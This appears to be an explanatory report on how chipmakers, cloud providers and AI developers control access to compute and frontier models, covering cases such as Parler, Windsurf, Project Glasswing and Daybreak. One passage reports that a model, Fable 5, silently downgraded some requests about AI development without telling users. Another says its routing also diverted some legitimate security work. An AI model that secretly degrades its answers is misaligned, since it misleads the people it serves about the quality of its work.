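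Newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, have a similar problem. A bank will usually finance a data centre only if a tenant has already promised to rent it for years. Nvidia now offers to make part of that promise itself, through a take-or-pay commitment to pay for a portion of the centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. This gives the bank a guaranteed minimum income to lend against. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips and also gives Nvidia a share of its revenue above the minimum, so Nvidia gets "paid twice", as Kress told investors.

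This financing can matter more than a place in the queue for chips. A neocloud that can't borrow can't order chips, so in some cases Nvidia's guarantee may determine whether the company enters the market. Kress pointed out that Nvidia makes no loans and that outside lenders judge each project on its merits, but the guarantee still affects how they judge it.

The clearest exclusive arrangement covers a site rather than a customer. Nvidia secured land, power and buildings through a partnership with SoftBank Energy at a campus called Portsmouth, which will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. OpenAI is to use the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia expects the site could go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. Sites with that much power are also scarce, and other chip designers won't be able to use this one.

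### What critics allege and what regulators have done

Nvidia itself has disclosed its investments, guarantees and reservations. Its critics allege that it uses them, together with its control over deliveries, to weaken competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, Nvidia's purchasing "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other contractors. This is a journalist's analysis, and proving it would require evidence that a competitor asked for capacity and couldn't get it because Nvidia had already booked it.

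A more serious allegation is that Nvidia punishes customers who deal with its competitors. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip start-up Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to a competitor. Nvidia has since formed a partnership with Groq. Bloomberg reported later in 2024 that the US Department of Justice was examining whether Nvidia penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

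The American inquiry had led to no public charges by late 2025. China's market regulator went further, announcing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerned the conditions the regulator set in 2020 when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. One condition required Nvidia to supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, which American export controls have since made difficult.

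On the earnings call, Kress responded to criticism of Nvidia by describing it as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", because it owns no cloud that competes with them. That removes one motive for favouritism, but revenue shares and investments create another. Nvidia earns more when the neoclouds it has backed do well, and it holds shares in some model developers but not in some of their competitors.

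Kress also answered the charge of circular financing, in which Nvidia invests in a company that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. She argued that the demand is real and the risk limited, since Nvidia could redeploy the equipment to other customers if a partner failed. This is convincing while chips are scarce, but if the AI boom ended, the partners might fail just when nobody else wanted the chips.

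Nvidia's disclosures show that it has the means and some motives to punish a buyer by delaying an order, but none of this evidence shows that it has done so. Only its internal records, or customers willing to testify, could show why it filled one order before another, and a customer still waiting for chips has good reason to keep quiet.

Competition law may also be too slow. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that cases against the large technology companies have taken years without restoring competition, and that keeping a market open is therefore much easier than reopening it. If a buyer proved in court that Nvidia had wrongly delayed an order, the ruling would probably come long after the chips were obsolete. Corrigan (2025) warns in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that control over computing infrastructure already lets established companies "pick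 winners and losers" in AI.

### Alternatives to Nvidia

Nvidia's largest customers have the most bargaining power. The biggest cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, bought $49 billion of the $89 billion in data centre products Nvidia sold in the quarter that ended in July 2026. They also have the money to design their own chips. Nvidia expects the other half of its data centre business to come from neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies, which Kress described as having no interest in designing chips. Nvidia becomes less dependent on the hyperscalers by helping neoclouds grow.

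Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. Its own chips, called TPUs, provide about three quarters of its computing capacity, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by the research group Epoch AI. The other hyperscalers, including Amazon with its Trainium chips, still rely mainly on Nvidia. Such custom chips were typically available only through their designer's own cloud, according to the OECD, but that is changing. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database compiled from company accounts and analysts' estimates.

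AMD sells GPUs to anyone, but it turned to AI later than Nvidia and has struggled to catch up. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the purchases went ahead. Nvidia, by contrast, invests in its customers. A buyer as large as OpenAI can evidently demand a great deal from a supplier that wants to break into the market.

Customers can buy AI chips from Google, Amazon or AMD instead of Nvidia, but those chips still depend on TSMC and the memory makers. If the shortage is in packaging or memory, Google and Nvidia compete for the same supply, and a buyer who switches may still have to wait. Nvidia's advance purchases could then limit how many chips its competitors can make.

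Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia in China and depends less on this supply chain. Chinese buyers have reason to want an alternative even when the law allows Nvidia to sell to them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report that supply limits let Nvidia fill only 1 percent of a $70 billion Chinese order for chips that comply with export rules.

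A glut would weaken Nvidia's hold over buyers faster than any of these competitors could. Once supply exceeded demand, customers could choose between sellers, and Nvidia would lose a sale if it refused an order. The Information reported growing questions about a possible glut in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast of a bottleneck until early 2028. Nvidia knows its order book better than outsiders do, but it also benefits if customers believe they should order early.

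### Who owns the world's AI compute

Years of these decisions have left most AI chips with a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total. The other 29 percent belonged to neoclouds, Chinese companies and many smaller owners, including governments.

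In these estimates, Epoch AI converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older GPU, based on its maximum speed, which may differ from its speed in practice. The data leave out smuggled chips and end before the neoclouds' expansion of 2026, in which Nvidia expected its partners to grow from about three gigawatts of capacity to eight. The hyperscalers' share may therefore have stopped rising, although they were also expected to invest a combined total of nearly $800 billion that year.

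Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Estimated use, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
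| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first few developers is uncertain. The difference in ownership is much clearer, since OpenAI and Anthropic were among the largest users of AI compute in the world but owned very little of it. Both rent from cloud companies, and some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, including Google and, more recently, SpaceX.

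## What can a cloud provider do to those who rely on it?

A cloud provider keeps possession of the machines it rents out, so it can cut off a customer while they are in use. Nvidia gives up that control when it delivers its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed to this risk because they rent from cloud providers, as are the many companies, courts and ministries that keep their email and records in the cloud.

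### What the provider controls

A customer reaches everything it rents through an account, so a provider that suspends the account can cut off access to servers, stored data and often staff email at once. The provider also sets how many GPUs each account may use and who gets new ones first. Customers can choose where to keep their data only from the locations the provider offers, and that choice helps determine whose laws apply.

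Providers set prices for their competitors as well as their customers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for its software than it charges its own cloud customers. A company that wants to run Microsoft's database software on Amazon's cloud may therefore pay extra.

A provider's terms of use can be very broad. In 2021, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) policy banned content that was "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable". Almost any large website contains something that could be called "otherwise objectionable". Enforcement depends on what the provider can see. It knows how much storage and processing each customer uses, because it bills for them, but it does not normally read what the customer stores.

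An accidental Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 gave some idea of how much depends on a single provider. It disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*.

### How customers become dependent

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider in a year. That figure doesn't prove customers are trapped, since satisfied customers would also stay. But many told the CMA that the burden of switching would outweigh the benefits, and it identified several reasons for this.

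A cloud provider can charge customers an egress fee to move their data out of its cloud. In *Appendix M*, the CMA assessed these fees by multiplying the data each British customer stored by the provider's list price, then comparing the result with the customer's annual cloud bill. It could not rely on the total customers paid to switch, because a low total might mean either that the fees are low or that they deter customers from switching. Suppose a company spends £100,000 a year and stores 90,000 gigabytes. At an invented price of 7 pence per gigabyte, moving its data out would cost £6,300, which is 6.3 percent of one year's bill, or 2.1 percent a year if spread over a typical three-year contract.

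The CMA published only ranges for the egress fees a customer would pay to switch clouds. The average customer would pay up to 5 percent of its annual bill in each of three years, or at most 5 to 10 percent if it paid all at once. The smallest customers would pay proportionately more, and a few customers would pay over 10 percent a year. Microsoft and Amazon objected that the estimates leave out the discounts large customers negotiate. The CMA replied that the estimates might also be too low, because a customer may have to run both clouds during a move and pay to transfer some data more than once. Either way, egress fees alone seem too small to explain why so few customers leave.

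The technical barriers probably matter more. A company that rents only plain servers can rebuild its system on another provider's, but one that uses its provider's own database, login system and AI tools has to rewrite the parts that depend on them and retrain its staff. AI may reduce this work. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA, a regulator, expected coding agents to make switching easier, "at least to a degree".

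Many customers also sign committed-spend agreements, promising to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. The CMA concluded that these agreements do not harm competition, since other providers can profitably match them. But an individual customer that ends its agreement early may still owe the rest of what it promised to spend, which adds to the cost of leaving.

Scarce AI capacity makes leaving harder still. A customer can copy its data to another provider but can't take its reserved GPUs, and during a shortage the new provider may have none available. A customer that has adapted its software to Google's or Amazon's own chips may also need to adapt it again. In 2025 this affected few cloud customers, since most of those renting large numbers of AI chips were model developers.

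### What the UK and EU have done about switching

AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 percent, according to the CMA. Worldwide, Kirkwood gives AWS 28 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, it calculated that if prices were 5 percent too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

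The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead. Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for switching customers for at least 180 days from when the customer decides to move even one service. AWS's earlier programme allowed 60 days and required customers to move everything out. Both also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once.

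By October AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds. The CMA will report again in spring 2027 and could still open a formal investigation. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, consider the end of egress fees harmless but unproductive. They want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products.

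The EU chose binding rules, and on 8 December 2026 it designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest digital platforms. Neither had met the law's usual numerical thresholds, which count users and suit consumer apps better than clouds. The European Commission relied instead on their size, their long-standing lead and the proprietary features that make switching difficult, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

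The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. They will have to let customers move data out continuously and in real time, and switch between software services offered through their clouds. But Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other duties were written with clouds in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits cloud services.

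The two regulators disagree about how much AI affects customers' choice of cloud. In July 2025 the CMA found that it played a limited role. Eleven months later the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The market may have changed between the two findings, as the CMA had predicted. If the Commission is right, customers who choose a cloud for its AI models will also become dependent on its storage and databases.

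### Four customers who lost service

Cheaper switching helps customers who have time to plan a move. In the following cases, the provider acted first.

Parler was a social network, popular with the American right, that removed few posts. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services just before midnight the next day, because Parler could not control posts that incited violence. Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, went offline on the night of 10 January. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores around the same time, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*.

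Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. But another clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend service, and any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) therefore left the suspension in place. The judge noted that constitutional free-speech rights restrict governments, not private companies such as AWS. The ruling was about who would probably win, and Parler dropped the case before a final judgment. It then filed a new suit in state court, which Amazon moved to federal court, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services* (2021).

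Parler came back online in mid-February, hosted by SkySilk. At least six other large providers had reportedly turned it down (PYMNTS, *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon*). Amazon's decision would have done much less damage if one of them had accepted Parler.

The second case began in February 2025, when President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order forbids Americans and American companies to provide services to anyone it covers. The first person sanctioned was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

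Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court, but not that Khan had lost access. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", which leaves unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account. Khan could ask the US Treasury to lift the sanctions, which Microsoft had no power to do.

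Microsoft was complying with its home government, but it may have had some room for judgement. After the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June, Microsoft told the *New York Times* that it had not suspended their accounts and had changed its policies since Khan lost access.

Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services in July 2025, a few days after the EU sanctioned it. Staff could not use email or Teams, and Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data. It petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of European rules. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, before the court ruled, and said it was discussing the matter with the EU.

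Microsoft had reason to be careful, since its large European subsidiaries must obey EU sanctions. But if the law had clearly required the suspension, Microsoft could hardly have reversed it so quickly. The suspension looks like caution about an uncertain law, and the customer bore the consequences. The lawsuit may have prompted Microsoft to reconsider, although its talks with the EU could also explain the change.

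In August 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith cited Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. No government had ordered the cut-off, and the ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

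Smith said Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists with sources inside the unit and the company found what Microsoft had missed. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, well before the cut-off. A customer with enough warning and another provider can evidently escape much of the effect of being cut off.

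| Customer | What it lost | Rule applied | Where it could appeal | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | All hosting | AWS's contract and use policy | US courts, which refused an injunction | Firm's own choice |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Email account | US sanctions order | US Treasury | Compliance with home government |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Email, Teams and, by its account, data | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Indian courts; Microsoft reversed itself first | Caution about the law |
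| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Some storage and AI services | Microsoft's terms of service | Microsoft; no public challenge | Firm's own choice |

Europeans worried most about the prosecutor's case, because Washington could use the same method against others. In April 2025, Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise would not help a European customer Microsoft cut off on its own initiative, as AWS did with Parler.

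### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

Some researchers want governments to use this control. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. The providers would secure the systems they host, keep records of large users, verify what those users report, and restrict access to compute for developers that break the law.

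The proposal relies mostly on information that providers already have. They know who pays, how many chips of which type a customer rents, and for how long. They can also measure network traffic and how heavily the chips are used. Training a large model uses thousands of chips together for weeks, with data constantly moving between them, whereas the load from a service answering users' questions rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think a provider can often tell the two apart without reading any code or data.

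A provider can also estimate how much compute a training run has used by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of full speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. At 30 percent, the total is about 9.3 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. The provider would therefore have to measure the chips' activity to know whether the run exceeded it.

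These measurements don't show what a model is for. A model that designs medicines and one that designs poisons could look the same from outside. Similarly, in the case of Unit 8200's recordings, Microsoft could see how much storage the unit used but says it could not see what the unit kept there. A developer could also split its work between two providers, so that each would see only half unless they pooled their records.

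The proposal also works badly for some of the largest developers. Google and Meta own most of the chips they train on, so Google's cloud business would report on its own parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic would face scrutiny from their suppliers, some of which compete with them. A regulator would need to directly inspect the developers that own their chips, or it would supervise only those that rent them.

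### OpenAI, Anthropic and their clouds

The first large partnership of this kind was nearly exclusive. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing capacity, and OpenAI agreed to spend billions of dollars on Azure and share its revenue. By mid-2025 the AI Now Institute was describing a shift from exclusivity to mutual dependence. OpenAI could use other clouds by then, but it still offered its API only through Azure and owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue.

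OpenAI has since gained more freedom. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In return OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured company. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to spend another $100 billion on AWS over eight years. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms in April 2026 to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, though Microsoft remains its main cloud partner and keeps a licence to its technology until 2032.

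Anthropic spread its business across several providers earlier. Amazon and Google both own shares in it and supply it with their chips. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, and in May it agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX.

If a cloud provider withdrew while chips were scarce, the developer would lose capacity at once and could not quickly replace it, whereas the provider could soon rent the chips to someone else. Using several clouds limits the damage, but Anthropic can't instantly move work from Amazon's chips to Google's, because the two need different software.

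Over several years, the provider has more to lose if a major customer goes. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion in commercial business it had under contract but not yet delivered. If OpenAI failed or left, Microsoft would have data centres built for a customer it no longer had, and its shares in OpenAI would lose value too. A provider this exposed is unlikely to cut off a major developer by choice, though a government order could still force it to. Smaller customers such as Parler, whose business was worth very little to Amazon, have no such protection.

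Using a smaller cloud only partly frees developers from dependence on the large providers. According to the AI Now Institute, the cloud company CoreWeave's filings when it went public in 2025 showed that it depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft.

Cloud providers also sell the developers' models to other businesses. A company can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If it buys through Amazon, it must follow Amazon's terms as well as Anthropic's, and either company can end its access.

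## How do model developers decide who may use a frontier model?

A developer that sells access through an API keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) on computers that it or its cloud provider controls. Every request goes to those computers, so the developer can reconsider at any time whether to serve a customer. A cloud provider can do the same, but it doesn't normally read what customers store, whereas a model has to process the text of a request to answer it. The model's developer therefore has much more information to act on.

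### Control over each request

Suppose a security researcher asks Claude to help break into a client's login system, with the client's consent. Anthropic can check the account's country, identity and permissions. A classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk, may then flag the request as possible hacking. The system can answer the request, refuse it or pass it to a less capable model. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic expected to divert some legitimate security work as well.

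*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) calls the power to end API access a "kill switch" and warns that a developer could also slow a customer's service, which is harder to detect. Developers need some of this control to keep out criminals and spammers. But a start-up whose requests start taking twice as long can't easily tell whether the developer is short of chips or is favouring someone else. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so OpenAI has a financial reason to serve Harvey better than other legal start-ups. Ramzanali and Rajan do not allege that it has done so.

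A few developers set the terms for most commercial use. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over who uses the model. It can still attach a licence, as Meta did with its Llama models, and in theory use the terms to discriminate between customers. But it would probably have to sue to stop someone who already had a copy.

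### Countries and owners

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, was about two uses that Anthropic would not allow. Developers also exclude customers by country, regardless of how they plan to use the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China, which has encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to build their own, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

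A company can get around country restrictions by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. To prevent this, Anthropic announced a rule in September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), that bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries.

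A hypothetical software company in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company could buy Claude as a Singaporean customer before the rule, but not after it. If the Beijing company cut its stake to 45 percent, the Singaporean company would pass the numerical test but might still fail the broader test of control, which Anthropic interprets.

Anthropic justified its ban on China-controlled firms by arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also argued that Chinese companies could use Claude for distillation (training a new model on a stronger model's answers) and then compete with American developers. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue and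 was the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

Anthropic's ownership rule works much like an economic sanction, except that a company wrote it. Anthropic did not cite any law that required the rule, and it applies in countries that have no such policy towards Chinese investors. Its effect on a company depends on what the company can use instead of Claude. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which The Decoder named among the companies the rule could affect, all develop their own models. A small company in Singapore with a Chinese parent may have more trouble replacing Claude.

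### Identity checks and approved users

For some uses, developers require users to verify their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The programme has had three tiers since October 2026.

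| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
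| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| **Who reviews** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

The requirements for the middle tier favour established companies. A firm that tests other companies' security can apply if it has a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. If it has neither, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A firm founded last month would probably not qualify, even if its founders were experts.

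Approved users also accept closer supervision. Anthropic retains their data by default to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it returns to the limit. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too.

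### Competitors

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, a restriction the company describes as standard in the industry. It briefly enforced a version of this restriction without telling users when it applied. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a 319-page safety document for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days and promised to tell users whenever the model downgraded a request.

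A deliberately weakened answer may lead a researcher to conclude that an idea doesn't work, whereas a visible refusal lets them turn to another model. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, partly because it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the disclosure but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow the advance of AI for safety's sake, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

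The best-documented commercial cut-off involved Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code. Windsurf offered several companies' models and recommended Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported that the two had reached a deal. About a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was ending nearly all of the start-up's direct access to the Claude 3 models.

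Windsurf wrote in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025, now on the website of its later owner, Cognition) that Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before reducing its Claude capacity, and that it had been "continuously willing to pay". Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other providers and discounted Google's Gemini by a quarter. Free users could reach Claude only with their own API key. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, some frustrated customers moved to other coding tools.

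Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news of OpenAI's planned takeover of the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing capacity, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported. Later events suggest that the shortage was the lesser reason. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and in mid-July Cognition agreed to buy what remained of the company. Two days later Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

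Anthropic seems to have objected to OpenAI in particular, rather than to Windsurf's competition with its own coding tool, Claude Code. Cognition also makes a competing tool, and Anthropic supplied it.

In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly blocked staff at xAI, a competing developer, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic thus limited whom its own customer could sell to, though Cursor could keep selling Claude to everyone else.

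### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

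Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out how selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

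Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits. Split equally among about 50 participants, the full amount would be roughly $2 million each, but Anthropic did not announce how it would divide the credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

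*Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when news of the model leaked in March, shares in seven security companies fell by 5 to 11 percent because investors feared it would replace the companies' products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners. Anthropic did not name the other five, which included Okta and Tenable, although they may have been among the unnamed organisations.

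On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement, many came from industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water, health care and communications. Many were vendors whose software numerous other organisations use. Anthropic's common criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

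Anthropic did not list the new members. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In its two announcements, Anthropic did not say how many organisations it considered, which ones it turned down or who made the final choice. It worked with the US government before the expansion but did not disclose whether officials had proposed or vetoed any organisations.

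Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access throughout the two months before the expansion, according to Axios. Companies usually lobby governments because governments make rules that bind them. Lobbying Anthropic suggests that these organisations thought its decision mattered and that they might be able to influence it.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic had just acknowledged that no developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos's hacking abilities safely, so it diverted many of the security requests made to Fable 5. This gave the public most of the model's abilities while limiting the most important security abilities to approved users. Anthropic offered Glasswing members the less restricted Mythos 5, but later that month a US export control order suspended access to both models.

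### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI also restricted its models' hacking abilities, but it relied more on applications than on invitations. It had started vetting security professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme before Glasswing began. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the programme offered in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

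On 11 May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined these models with its coding agent and a network of security companies. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. All three were also in Glasswing.

In August OpenAI divided approved users into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. Both require identity checks, monitoring and legal statements about how the applicant will use the model. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the model for Red users completed 95 percent, while the general model completed 2 percent for Blue users and 1.5 percent for everyone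 else.

Most organisations will rely on a security company to use these models for them. OpenAI's partners, including Accenture, IBM and PwC, can use the models on a client's systems but can't pass on access to them (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic has a similar rule. A hospital with no security experts may prefer this arrangement, but it then depends on both the developer and the consultant and pays at least one of them.

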